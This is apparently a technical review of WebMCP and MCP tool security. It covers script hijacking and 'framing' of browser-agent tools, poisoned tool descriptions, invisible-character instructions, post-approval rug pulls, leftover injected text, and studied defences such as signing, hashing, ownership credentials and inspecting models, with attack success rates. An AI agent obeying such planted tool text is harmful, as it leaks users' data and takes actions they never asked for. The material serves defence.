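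WebMCP may have fewer false labels than P3P did. P3P had dozens of codes, while `readOnlyHint` is either true or false, so sites are less likely to mislabel a tool by mistake. Users are also more likely to notice an order they didn't want than a site's misuse of a cookie. Sites also gain less from a false label, since a tool without `readOnlyHint` still works and may only need a confirmation, whereas Internet Explorer rejected third-party cookies without a policy.

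Leon and colleagues expected that errors would have fallen over time if Internet Explorer had treated faulty policies as unsatisfactory. A browser agent could similarly ignore `readOnlyHint` when it conflicts with the tool's other metadata, such as a `consequentialHint` or a description that mentions placing an order. This would catch some careless publishers without testing the tool, but it would miss a deceptive one whose false hint matches a false description.

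## Does a page's origin show who published a tool?

An agent that believes safety labels only from sites it trusts must know whose labels it is reading. The best evidence in a tool's entry is the origin, which the browser supplies and another site cannot forge. If the browser lists `order_status` under `https://shop.example`, a document from shop.example registered it.

A page's origin does not show which company published a tool, because third-party scripts on a shop's page share the shop's origin. Embedded frames from other companies have their own origins, so the difficulty with frames is deciding who else may find and call their tools.

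### Third-party scripts as publishers

Under the *WebMCP* draft, the browser checks a tool's registration but not which script requested it. An agent on a shop's page therefore cannot tell from the tool's entry whether the shop or an analytics company's script registered it.

The rule against duplicate names also favours whichever script runs first. If the analytics script registers `order_status` before the shop does, the shop's registration fails with an error and the agent finds only the analytics company's version.

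A script may also be able to replace a tool after it is registered. A publisher can withdraw a tool with an abort controller, an object linked to the tool at registration. Another script that obtains this object can withdraw the tool and register its own under the same name. According to W3C (2026), the WebMCP group agreed in March that nobody should be able to unregister a tool they did not register. But scripts in one page share the same environment, so enforcing this rule partly depends on how well the site guards its controllers.

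A script that runs early enough can replace the browser's `registerTool` function with its own, and then read or change every tool the page registers afterwards. This is called monkey-patching. At a meeting on 5 March, W3C's group expected scripts to use it if browsers gave them no way to list a page's tools. Chrome now has a function for listing tools, `getTools()`, which returns the shop's tools to any script in the shop's page. The script can run them with `executeTool()`.

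A publisher may not need a script, since a site can make a tool by annotating an HTML form. In August 2026, Farolino (2026), a Google engineer who edits the WebMCP draft, described a request to turn off form-based tools in documents where scripting is disabled. Without that change, such a document could register a tool that another document then runs. Farolino did not oppose the request but wanted a general rule for what such documents may do. If a site lets customers post HTML and removes only the scripts, an annotated form might remain and make the customer a publisher.

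### The Tool Surface Poisoning study

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do after compromising a script that the victim's site loads from elsewhere, such as an advertising library or a file on a content delivery network. The attacker wants the agent to call a malicious tool and include sensitive data in the call. Ideally, the agent also finishes the user's task, so that nothing looks wrong.

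The researchers ran three models, all since succeeded by newer ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5-flash. Each model worked on four tasks:

- finding an article on AI safety and saving it to a knowledge base
- turning weekly sales data into a report and emailing it to managers
- applying a coupon to a shopping cart and checking out
- updating the driver for a graphics card

Every task had a correct sequence of tool calls, which for the checkout was `get_cart`, `apply_coupon` and `checkout`. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. The malicious tools sent the data as soon as an agent called them, so the success rate is in effect the rate at which agents called them.

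Lee and colleagues divide the attacks into hijacking, which changes the tools an agent can find, and framing, which changes how the agent interprets a tool's purpose. The table shows the success rate for each model, the average, and the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5-flash | Average | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
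| Hijacking: withdraw the real tool and reuse its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Hijacking: take the name before the real tool registers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Framing: add a tool described as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Framing: put the same kind of instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Hijacking and framing combined | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

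Hijacking nearly always worked because the agent had no genuine tool of that name left to choose. It was also easy to notice, since the false tools usually broke the task at its first step. They did so because of how the researchers built them, and a false tool that returned a believable answer might let the task continue.

Framing worked less often but was much harder to notice. The malicious tool's description included an instruction to call the tool before a genuine step, such as sending an email. The agent often did so and then sent the email as asked. A user who checked only that the email had arrived would have found nothing wrong, although the study did not test whether real users notice.

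Timing mattered for both kinds of attack. Framing with a misleading description succeeded in 82% of runs if the attacker added the tool before any sensitive data had entered the agent's context, but in 28% if the attacker waited until just before the final action. In a separate timing test, replacing a genuine tool always worked when the attacker finished before the agent started, and never worked after the agent had read the tool list. Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement must come before the first call to the tool. Their figures suggest an earlier cut-off, because replacement failed at all three late moments they tried, and two of those came before that call.

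Browser makers already test for this kind of swap. One of the shared tests in Mozilla's code checks that a call meant for a withdrawn tool does not reach a new tool registered in its place. That behaviour protects an agent that read the list of tools before the swap, but an agent that reads it afterwards gets only the false tool's entry, with no earlier entry to compare it to.

Better models are unlikely to solve hijacking. Both hijacking attacks succeeded every time against the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only slightly less often against the newer models. The average success rate of framing with a misleading description fell from 74% with the older models to 59% with the newer ones, but only because Claude's rate fell from 75% to 38%, while GPT's rose from 72% to 78%. A future model might learn to reject suspicious descriptions, but if a hostile script copies the shop's metadata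 for `order_status` word for word, the description contains nothing suspicious to detect.

### Descriptions, names and `readOnlyHint`

Agents called an added tool only when its name or description gave them a reason to. When the researchers added one with a neutral name and description, such as `data_processor`, no model called it.

To find out which metadata fields led models to call a tool, Lee and colleagues fixed one task and changed one field at a time on a tool called `audit_logger`. A misleading description alone produced calls in 93% of runs, and `readOnlyHint` alone in 87%. With both, every model called the tool every time. Misleading text in the input schema led only Gemini to call the tool, for an average of 33%.

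The comparison doesn't establish that the hint caused the 87% rate. The neutral tool in this test, which no model called, was named `diagnostic_probe`, while the name `audit_logger` already suggests a routine step in office work, so some of the effect may be due to the name. Each model's rate was also a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five runs per model. Across all four tasks, a tool that relied on `readOnlyHint` and a modest description succeeded in only 6% of runs. The hint may make an already plausible tool more attractive, but there is little evidence that it persuades an agent by itself.

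The effect of names is uncertain for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues report that a plausible business name alone achieved 39%, but they also say that the tool's description in that test warned of problems if the agent skipped the tool, so the name was not the only influence. Official-looking tags such as "[REQUIRED]" did worse, at 17%. An ordinary sentence about the order of steps swayed the models more easily.

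### What the proposed remedies need

Lee and colleagues propose four changes to WebMCP. The browser would give each tool a permanent internal identifier, tied to its origin, its document or frame, and the source of the script that registered it. If anyone replaced a tool or changed its metadata, the agent would have to recheck its plan before calling the tool. Tools would declare which data they use and where they send it, and third-party tools would receive no sensitive data by default. Finally, the browser would log every registration, change and call, and high-risk actions such as payments would need the user's explicit consent.

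The researchers built simple versions of the first and third proposals. One rejected any tool that reused a registered name from a different origin, and the other limited the inputs that an agent could send to third-party tools. With these defences in place, the success rate fell to 0% for all five attacks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In most attempts the agent still called the target tool, but no data reached the attacker. Restricting the data can therefore protect a user even when the attacker has fooled the model.

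Browsers could not adopt these defences as they are, because the defences depend on information that browsers do not currently attach to tools. The defences ran in a separate program between the agent and the page, and that program treated the attacker's tools as coming from another origin. On a real page, a third-party script has the shop's origin, so a rule that compares origins would accept the script's tools. The rule about names also rejects whichever tool arrives second, and in one of the hijacking attacks the shop's own tool arrives second. To stop that attack, the program presumably already had a record that the name belonged to the shop.

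The study's results could differ in Chrome, because the page used a polyfill (JavaScript that imitates a browser feature) instead of Chrome's own WebMCP, and the agent ran outside the browser. However, the draft also has the two weaknesses that allowed hijacking, which are first-come, first-served names and a shared origin.

WebMCP adds little to this danger for data the shop already holds. A hostile script on shop.example can already read the cart, record what the customer types and send requests from the customer's account. In the checkout task, much of the data at stake would have been on the page anyway. The danger grows for everything else in the agent's context, because a tool gives the script a way to obtain information that only the agent has, such as an earlier part of the conversation or text from another site. A tool can also influence what the agent does next.

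### Issue #159

The WebMCP group has an open issue on this problem, #159, "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context", which Yoav Weiss of Shopify started. "3P" means third-party, and the top-level context is the page itself, not a frame inside it.

According to W3C's minutes, the group's discussion of the issue on 16 April 2026 was almost entirely about frames. The stated problem was that a frame may have information that the surrounding page should not get. The group resolved to let a tool's publisher choose which origins may use the tool. This can keep a bank's tools away from an advertising script on shop.example if the tools are in a frame from the bank's own origin and the bank does not share them with the shop. It does not separate the advertising script from the shop's own tools.

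Separating scripts within a page would be a much larger change to the web. Chromium's *web platform security guidelines* call the origin the web's primary security boundary and warn that a new kind of boundary may be impossible to maintain. The browser could record which file registered a tool, but even that record can mislead, because a script such as Cloudflare's loads from an address on the customer's own site.

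A site can use the existing boundary by loading another company's product in a frame instead of as a script. Johann Hofmann, who took part in the group's security work, pointed out the security benefits of this choice, according to W3C's minutes from 2 April. A frame suits a chat widget, which mostly needs its own area of the page, better than an analytics script, which has to observe the rest of the page. The shop could instead move its most sensitive tools into a frame on a separate origin, such as `https://pay.shop.example`, where scripts on the main page could not reach them by default.

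### A bank frame inside shop.example

Suppose the checkout page at shop.example embeds a frame from bank.example, where customers can pay from their accounts. The bank wants to offer a tool, `payment_status`, that reports whether a payment has gone through. Two settings control who can use it.

The shop controls the first, a permissions policy called `tools`. A permissions policy is a browser mechanism by which a page decides which features its frames may use. Because the bank's frame comes from another origin, its attempt to register a tool fails by default. To allow it, the shop adds an attribute to the frame:

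```html
<iframe src="https://bank.example/pay" allow="tools"></iframe>
```

The bank controls the second setting, a list called `exposedTo`, which it supplies when it registers the tool. The list names the other origins that may find and call the tool:

```js
// Inside the frame, on https://bank.example
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'payment_status',
  description: 'Reports whether the current payment has gone through.',
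  execute: async () => checkPayment()
}, { exposedTo: ['https://shop.example'] });
```

The browser accepts only secure origins in this list. It first compares a document's origin with the bank's, and shows the document the tool if they match. Otherwise, it looks for the document's origin in the list and hides the tool if it isn't there. One of the shared tests in Mozilla's code checks that when a frame supplies no list, only that frame can see its tool.

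The shop's page must also ask for the bank's tools by name. According to Klepper and Beaufort, `getTools()` returns only same-origin tools unless the caller lists other origins:

```js
// In the surrounding page, on https://shop.example
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools({
  fromOrigins: ['https://bank.example']
});
```

This request lets the shop decide whose tools it receives. Otherwise, any frame with the `tools` permission could add tools to the shop's list. At W3C's meeting on 14 May, Reilly Grant asked whether a page should have to opt in before receiving possibly malicious tools from other origins. Dominic Farolino preferred the approach of `postMessage()`, an existing function for sending messages between origins, in which the recipient checks who sent each message. Grant agreed, and the group adopted it. Chrome's current rule is stricter because the page must name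 the origins in advance.

Once the shop has the entry for `payment_status`, it can call the tool, and the bank's code runs inside the bank's frame. Suppose the page also has a frame from chat.example. The bank's settings then have these effects:

| Settings for the bank's frame | Scripts in the shop's page | Frame from chat.example | Browser's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No `allow="tools"` | No tool to find | No tool to find | No tool to find |
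| `allow="tools"`, no `exposedTo` list | Cannot find or call it | Cannot find or call it | Can find and call it |
| `allow="tools"`, `exposedTo` lists shop.example | Can find and call it after naming bank.example | Cannot find or call it | Can find and call it |

When the bank lists shop.example, it gives access to every script in the shop's page, including the analytics script. The bank may trust the shop but know nothing about the analytics company. Chrome for Developers advises sites to share tools that act for a user only with origins they trust to act for the user. A bank following this advice would also have to consider whose code those origins load.

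The last column of the table depends on a distinction between two kinds of agent. A shop's own assistant, written in JavaScript and running in the page, has to use `getTools()` and is subject to both settings. The browser's agent doesn't run in the page. In the draft's example of how a browser might supply it with tools, the browser collects all the registered tools from the page and every frame inside it, without using the `exposedTo` lists.

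Under the draft, the browser is expected to give its agent each tool's origin so that the model can take account of the different parties. Tool names must be unique only within a single document, so the chat company's frame could register its own `order_status`, leaving the agent with two tools of that name from two origins. If the model received only the names and descriptions, it could not identify the shop's tool.

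A tool's origin should also stay the same while the tool exists. An old browser feature, `document.domain`, lets pages on related hosts such as `shop.example` and `pay.shop.example` relax the separation between them. In August 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) stated that WebMCP does not work in documents with this feature enabled, which keeps the origin stable. Google's October revision of the page no longer includes the rule.

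Sharing is also limited to a page and its frames. If shop.example opens the bank in a new window, neither can use `exposedTo` to share tools with the other, according to a test description in Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 59599*.

### The April 2026 debate

The case for letting frames offer tools came from embedded services. At the meeting on 2 April, Victor Huang gave the example of a scheduling service that people add to their websites by pasting in a frame. A visitor's agent should be able to use the service's tools to book a meeting, without the website's owner having to write any code. The owner has no particular interest in the tools, and the service only has to opt in. Under the present rules, however, the owner must add `allow="tools"`, so frames already on websites would need a small change.

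On 16 April Farolino presented a design for frames. It left open who should be able to use a tool if its publisher lists nobody, and whether the surrounding page should be able to restrict a frame's list.

Hofmann wanted the answer to the first question to be nobody, not even the agent. Hofmann was worried about a bank that offers tools for making transactions. Suppose that prize.example, a malicious site, embeds the bank's page and grants it the `tools` permission. The attacker cannot call the bank's transfer tool directly, but can write text on prize.example that persuades the visitor's agent to call it. Hofmann considered this close to a violation of the same-origin policy, because one site would cause actions on another, and thought it could discourage sites from adopting WebMCP.

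Farolino replied that an agent is an extension of its user, and that an attacker who could trick the user into pressing the same buttons can already carry out the same attack. Farolino also hoped that sites with sensitive tools would check who was embedding them, but wondered whether this was too much to ask. Hofmann asked in response why the group should not choose safe defaults.

Farolino's comparison has some merit. Attackers have long used clickjacking, which hides a framed page under a misleading button so that the user clicks on the page unknowingly. Banks protect themselves by telling browsers not to let other sites embed their pages, and this would block the attack from prize.example. The attack also works only if the user is signed in within the frame, and browsers often withhold a site's login cookies when another site embeds it.

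But some services, including payment forms and the scheduling tool in Huang's example, exist to be embedded, so they cannot forbid embedding altogether. An agent can also be easier to trick than a person. A clickjacker has to get the user's pointer to the right place, whereas text on the page may be enough to trick an agent that already has the tool available. Hofmann's default would add very little work for an honest service, which already has to write code to register its tools and could add one line to share them with agents. If a bank forgot that line, its tool wouldn't work, which is much less harmful than an unwanted transfer.

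This advantage would shrink if developers copied the extra line without thinking. Benjamin VanderSloot warned that code examples online would often include unsafe defaults. Khushal Sagar raised a similar concern about someone copying code they had found into a frame, and added that agents would mix tools from different frames in ways that neither the frame nor the page could control.

Weiss took a position between the two, agreeing with Hofmann about safe defaults but suggesting that a tool with no list should be available to agents and hidden from other origins. Sagar supported this.

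On the second question, Hofmann wanted the surrounding page to have control because a frame could offer a helpful tool at first and later use it to insert harmful text into the page's context. Weiss saw no immediate need for such a restriction but wanted it to remain possible. Currently, the shop can refuse all of a frame's tools by leaving out `allow="tools"`, but no setting lets it accept one tool and block another.

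The group resolved to specify `exposedTo` as a list that publishers supply when they register a tool, combined with the permissions policy. The resolution did not mention agents. The May draft in effect follows Weiss's suggestion, because an empty list hides a tool from other origins but still lets the browser's agent collect it.

The bank is therefore still exposed to the attack that Hofmann described. The permissions policy does not help, because the malicious site is the one that grants permission. The `exposedTo` list does not help either, because the call comes from the browser's agent. The bank has to protect itself by forbidding other sites to embed the page, or by checking which site has embedded it before registering any tools. The browser could also withhold a frame's tools from its agent, since the draft describes how agents collect tools only as an example.

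The design may still change in response to outside reviews. In late May, after the group added a security and privacy section to the draft, Hofmann said the section covered the risks of AI agents but could include more on traditional web security, according to W3C's minutes. By 20 August, according to W3C, WebMCP had a draft threat model, but its architecture, privacy and security reviews were all unfinished. Farolino said security was one of the biggest obstacles in the architecture review, partly because people unfamiliar with WebMCP confused it with other features.

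### What browser extensions can do regardless

A browser extension is a small program that the user installs and gives access to some or all sites. With that access, it can run code inside a page and the frames on it. An extension with permission for both shop.example and bank.example could therefore request tools from within each. The browser would treat each request as same-origin, so the bank's `exposedTo` list would not keep the extension out.

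Chrome's developers intend extensions to have this kind of access. According to Chromium, extensions already let agents that use cloud models discover and call WebMCP tools. Google's example extensions find a page's tools and run them in response to typed requests. A site that registers a tool should therefore expect extension agents, as well as the browser's own, to find it.

Extensions also weaken the origin as evidence of who published a tool. An extension can insert a script that runs among the page's own scripts, and if that script registers a tool, the tool has the page's origin. An agent would see a shop.example tool that neither the shop nor any company it hired had written. The group was still working out the rules in April. According to the minutes, the community group for browser extensions asked whether extensions should be able to offer their own tools to the browser or to websites,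 and the question was not settled at that meeting.

The developers of early tools of this kind knew about the risks. Nahas (2025) warned in *Known Security Issues With WebMCP* that a browser extension called MCP-B could share data between websites at the agent's discretion. This would bypass the same-origin policy, and a banking app's data might reach a malicious site. Nahas also noted that a site records the agent's actions under the user's access, so its logs do not record whether the user or the agent acted. Google advises developers of extension agents to restrict which origins their agents deal with. Websites cannot enforce that restriction, so they depend on the extension's developer and on the user who decides what to install.

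## Can tool descriptions be authenticated, and what would that prove?

Any script on shop.example can register a tool under the shop's origin, so an agent can't determine from the origin alone who wrote `order_status`. A publisher can cryptographically sign a description so that others can check who approved it, and an agent can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the description to detect later changes. Both checks can pass even if the description is false.

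### What the connection and the origin prove

When a browser opens `https://shop.example`, the server presents a certificate to prove that it controls that domain name. Encryption then prevents anyone on the network from reading or changing the page, so a hostile wireless network can't rewrite the description of `order_status`. None of this is evidence that the shop is honest, because a fraudster can easily get a certificate for their own domain.

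The certificate identifies the server that answers for the domain, which may not be the server that generated the page. If the shop uses Cloudflare's preview, for example, the visitor's browser cannot distinguish the shop's lines from those Cloudflare added.

The origin attached to each tool separates the shop's page from a bank's frame, but not the shop's own scripts from the analytics company's.

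### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The publisher computes a signature from the tool's metadata with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the metadata:

```
signature = Sign(private key, metadata)
Verify(public key, metadata, signature) = valid or invalid
```

The signature check fails if even one letter of the metadata has changed, so a valid result proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

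Suppose shop.example signs the metadata of `order_status`, including the description "Returns the delivery status of one of the customer's orders" and `readOnlyHint: true`, but its server also cancels the order when the tool is called. The signature is still valid, because the check uses only the metadata, the signature and the public key. The signature gives the customer some evidence for a complaint. The shop could not easily blame the false description on a hacked advertising script, which would not have had the private key.

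Signing the metadata also doesn't link it to the tool's code. The analytics company's script could copy the shop's signed metadata and register it first, with a different function. An agent would then find the shop's valid signature on a tool that runs the analytics company's code. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover the function as well, and the browser would have to check that it was running the signed function. Even then, any other script in the page could change what `order_status` does by replacing the browser's `fetch` function, which the tool uses to contact the shop.

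Signing a whole program is more practical for tools that people install, such as an MCP server on their own computer. But the signature still shows only where the program came from. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents. It keeps a salary sheet from one call and, in a later call, hides it in the request that sends an invoice to an approved text-recognition service. The signature covers the hidden routine too. They cite the backdoor in XZ, a compression program, as a real case of maintainer-signed releases that contained hidden code.

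### Changes after approval

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text or file. Almost any change to the text produces a different hash, so an agent that stores the hash of a tool's metadata can tell later whether the metadata has changed. The agent can do this without the publisher's cooperation.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an attack that such a check could catch. Researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server offered a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agent then exposed the messages without asking the user. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a test server changed the description of its `list_dir` tool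 the second time the client requested the server's tool list. The user had already approved the first version, and nothing in the protocol signalled the change.

The same study examined instructions written in invisible characters, which do not appear on the approval screen but are in the text the model receives. A hash or signature covers those characters too, so the agent could confirm that a description had not changed since a person approved it, even if nobody had noticed the hidden instruction.

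A hash of the metadata doesn't cover the function in the page or the code on the server. An agent could hash the function too, or test the tool repeatedly and compare its replies. The table shows which changes at shop.example each method could reveal.

| Change to `order_status` | Hash of the metadata | Hash of the page's tool code | Repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description gains a false claim | Reveals it | Misses it | Miss it |
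| The function in the page starts sending order numbers to an advertiser | Misses it | Reveals it | Miss it if the replies stay the same |
| The server starts returning wrong delivery dates | Misses it | Misses it | May reveal it |
| The server starts sending order numbers to an advertiser | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it if the replies stay the same |

Browsers already support one kind of code hash. A site can attach a hash to a third-party script, and the browser won't run the script if the file has changed. This would block the analytics company's file if an attacker had altered it, but it would also block the company's own updates until the shop changed the hash, so the method is awkward for scripts that change often.

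Hashes have two further weaknesses. On a first visit the agent has no earlier hash to compare against, so a site that lies from the start passes every later check. A different hash also does not show whether the change matters. Shopify's rewording of `update_cart` to warn that the tool removes unlisted items would change the hash, and so would correcting a spelling mistake.

### Testing behaviour instead of text

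*ProbeID* identifies a tool by testing it repeatedly. When someone approves the tool, the system records its responses to a bank of valid inputs. Later it sends a secret random selection of those inputs to each tool that might be the approved one, and selects the tool whose responses are closest to the record. If no tool's responses are close enough, or the best two match it about equally well, the system selects none.

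The number of test inputs needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Let `N` be the number of candidates, including the genuine tool, and `δ` the acceptable chance of picking a wrong one. Let `γ` be the smallest margin by which a wrong tool's average disagreement with the record exceeds the genuine tool's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then it is enough to send `m` random inputs, where

`m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)`

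With nine candidates, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, the system needs 48 inputs. With 90 candidates it needs only 66, but it has to send each one to every candidate, so the total number of calls rises from 432 to 5,940.

In a trial with a working agent, impostor tools with copied descriptions corrupted 15 of 16 tasks without this check and 9 of 16 with it. The agent completed as many tasks with the check as without it. The check can detect an impostor only if at least one recorded input makes it reply differently from the genuine tool. Two replacement tools matched the genuine ones on every recorded input, so they always passed. A tool that gives the right replies while secretly copying the data would also pass.

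The method works better for a calculator than for a shop's tools. The correct reply from `order_status` changes as the parcel moves, so an ordinary delivery could look like a replaced tool. An agent also couldn't safely test `complete_checkout`, because it would have to place 48 orders.

### Proposals to sign tools, and who uses them

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed one of the earlier signing schemes for MCP. The provider signs the tool's definition, which includes its description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and can hide or block a tool that fails. Once the user approves the tool, the client stores its version and hash. It asks for approval again if the version is new, or if the hash has changed but the version number has not. The client can warn about an older version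 or refuse it.

The client also needs the right public key, or an attacker could sign a copied tool with a different key and claim to be the original provider. Bhatt and colleagues suggest distributing keys with the agent's software or through a trusted registry. In a variant of the scheme, a separate identity provider uses OAuth, a common system for granting one service access to another, to vouch for the tool. The researchers published demonstration code but no measurements of how well the scheme works.

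ETDI can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests its server accepts and the replies it sends. This would expose a server that began to accept a new kind of input. It might not expose the rug pull in the paper's example, in which the provider of a wallpaper tool changes its code to upload financial documents and keeps the old version number. The provider could leave the signed definition and the API contract unchanged. Permissions are a better defence here. If the user had allowed the tool only to use the internet and change the wallpaper, and the computer enforced those limits, the tool could not open the documents.

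Later proposals extend the signed record. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines it, for a tool `t`, as

`Sign(private key, H(definition of t) || version || timestamp || dependencies)`

where `H` is a hash function, `||` joins the items, and the last item is a hash of the other software the tool relies on. Before each call, the client compares the definition with the approved hash and checks that the version has not gone backwards. Providers' records also go into a log modelled on certificate transparency, the public record of website certificates. With a public log, other people could notice if a provider had signed a special definition for one victim, which no single agent could detect from its own stored hashes.

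MCP has adopted none of this. *MCP-38* lists unsigned tool definitions and the absence of a change log among the protocol's weaknesses. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a proposal to make servers publish a hash for every tool was still open on 1 May. Sharif's *MCPS* (2026) proposes signing both tool definitions and individual messages, but its 21 August revision is still a draft. The charter of MCP's security group lists server identity and provenance as topics for discussion. The group is also considering whether to treat a change after approval as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again or a security event.

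Some companies and projects have gone ahead with their own checks:

- Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that servers in the Windows 11 registry would need signed code and fixed tool definitions. Microsoft's developer documentation now requires a server's tools, descriptions and schemas to match its manifest, a file listing them in advance. A server that does not match will no longer run in the default mode.
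- Vercel, a web development company, added functions to its agent toolkit that fingerprint tools and detect changes, according to the release notes for Vercel's *ai@7.0.19*. The application has to store the fingerprints and decide what to do about a change. The fingerprint covers the description, input schema and title, but hints are not on that list, so a server might be able to switch on `readOnlyHint` unnoticed.
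- Assay's *ADR-011* (2026) records that this open-source project could sign tool definitions with a local key by February, while support for a public signing log was pending.

Vercel has a tool that copies a server's tool definitions into the developer's own code, as the company's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* explains. The agent keeps using the copied text even if the server later publishes something different. This protects the agent from new malicious descriptions, but the copy may become false if the server's behaviour changes.

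These deployments are exceptions. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, found no intentional defence against poisoned descriptions in any of 12 agent frameworks. WebMCP has no equivalent. The tool entries in Klepper and Beaufort's documentation have an origin but no signature. A site that changes its tools as the user moves around would also have to sign new text continually, probably with a private key kept on a live server, where an intruder could use it.

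### Outside review

Unlike a publisher's signature, a review by someone else can provide evidence of how a tool behaves. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries compare each tool's description with its code before listing it. Microsoft's registry requirements include security testing, and the NSA advises organisations that audit code to give MCP servers their strictest review.

A reviewer can sign a hash of the version it examined, so an agent can tell which version the review covers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a related system, already in production in a product called enclawed. The agent admits a server only if it has a signed clearance, and a list limits which of the server's tools the agent may use. Clearance for individual tools and a way to revoke clearances were still future work.

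A signed review proves that the reviewer approved a particular version. The value of that approval depends on the reviewer's skill and on whether they could see all the relevant code. The system also needs a step where someone can refuse an unreviewed tool. Windows has a registry, and a company can restrict which servers its staff install, but the web has no such step. A browser could require reviews for website tools, but it would then exclude most small sites or need a very large number of reviewers.

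### Ownership credentials in WebMCP-Phalanx

Signatures and reviews do little against a hostile script already running in the shop's page. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a defence for cases where the attacker controls an advertising or analytics script that the site has loaded. Its browser layer keeps records about each tool, and its agent layer decides how to handle the tool's text.

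When a script registers a tool, the browser layer gives that script an ownership credential, an object that other scripts cannot forge. Any script must present this credential to overwrite or remove the tool. An attacker's attempts to overwrite and remove tools both succeeded in 20 of 20 trials without credentials and in 0 of 20 with them, and every attempt to forge a credential failed. In a related test, genuine responses rose from 0 of 20 to 20 of 20.

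The results from tests without defences may overstate the danger in Chrome. The researchers tested a JavaScript stand-in for the browser feature, based on the draft of 17 June. The April draft of *WebMCP* already rejected duplicate names, and a script needs a tool's abort controller to withdraw it, which makes the controller a kind of ownership credential. Lee and colleagues also criticise WebMCP for listing tools without an origin, but Chrome's list now includes the origin.

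An ownership credential lets the browser check that the script asking to remove a tool, such as `order_status`, still has the credential issued when the tool was registered. The browser doesn't need to know whose script it is. The check therefore doesn't prove that the script belongs to the shop, because the browser would give a credential to a malicious partner's script on the same terms. A script also loses the protection if it leaks its credential or removes tools whenever another script asks.

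The credential can even work against the shop, because if an impostor registers `order_status` first, the shop cannot remove the impostor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve this problem.

### Trust labels and the inspecting model

The browser layer uses its records to label each tool green, yellow or red. A green tool has a valid credential and has behaved as declared. A yellow tool also has a valid credential but is declared to change something. A red tool has no valid credential, or the browser has observed it behaving differently from its declaration.

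Lee and colleagues tested how well these labels, and two stronger defences, stopped tools that contained malicious text. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker. The table gives the number of successes in 80 runs.

| Defence | Malicious description | Malicious returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Trust labels only | 71 | 38 |
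| Removing text by a fixed rule | 25 | 2 |
| Separate inspecting model | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone barely changed the results. The attacking script had registered its tool in the normal way, so the tool had a valid credential and the browser layer marked it as trusted. Successful attacks using malicious descriptions rose from 69 to 71. Lee and colleagues think the label may have misled the agent further, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance. Labels were also poorly suited to returned content, because the browser assigned them at registration, before the malicious text existed.

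The fixed rule removed text regardless of its meaning. It worked well for returned content, which a placeholder can replace, but less well for descriptions because the tool's name remained. In tests that varied only the name, the success rate was 0% with an irrelevant name and 70% with one that sounded like an essential step.

The inspecting model reads the tool's description and input schema before they reach the main agent, and later reads the content the tool returns. It has no permission to call tools, so a malicious instruction that fools it cannot directly cause an action. It blocked all 80 malicious descriptions, and the name made no difference in the separate naming test. The two attacks that still succeeded through returned content did so because the main agent called a tool based on its name before the inspection was complete. Lee and colleagues propose holding all calls until the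 inspecting model has checked all the metadata. An attacker who knew the inspecting model's instructions and learned from each attempt got past the description check with 15 of 16 payloads.

The inspecting model did not clearly reduce the agent's usefulness. Under attack by malicious descriptions, the protected agent completed 56 of 80 tasks, compared with 61 of 80 for an agent that faced no attack. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could miss a drop of ten percentage points or more. The undefended agent completed 66 tasks while under attack, more than either of the others, so a user who judged agents only by whether they finished the job might have preferred the compromised one. In the checkout task, the malicious tool's name seems to have led that agent through more of the steps.

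### Text that outlives its tool

Many sites change what the user sees without loading a new document, so a tool from one view can remain available in the next. Phalanx requires each tool to have a declared lifetime, either the whole session or the current view. The browser layer removes the short-lived tools when the view changes.

Clearing a page's tools does not remove text that those tools have already returned. In one test, a tool on the first page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs with no defence, and in 70% when the first page's tools were cleared. The instruction was still in the agent's conversation history, so the agent could follow it without the original tool.

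With the full system, which also cancelled the trust label on any text from a cleared tool, the rate fell to 0%. The agent completed its task in every run, compared with 80% of runs when the browser layer only cleared the tools. In the other 20%, the agent treated the leftover text as true and stopped to ask the user to confirm an invented transfer. To apply this remedy, an agent has to record which tool produced each piece of text in its context, because a label on the tool alone is lost when the tool disappears.

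The evidence for Phalanx comes from small samples and one main model. No attack succeeded in 80 runs, but even if those runs were independent, the true success rate for similar attacks could be almost 4%. The JavaScript stand-in had fewer privileges than a real browser, so a version built into the browser might resist tampering better. But the stand-in could only imitate a trustworthy record of which script did what, so the results that depend on such a record assume that browsers could supply one.

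### Two missing pieces of information

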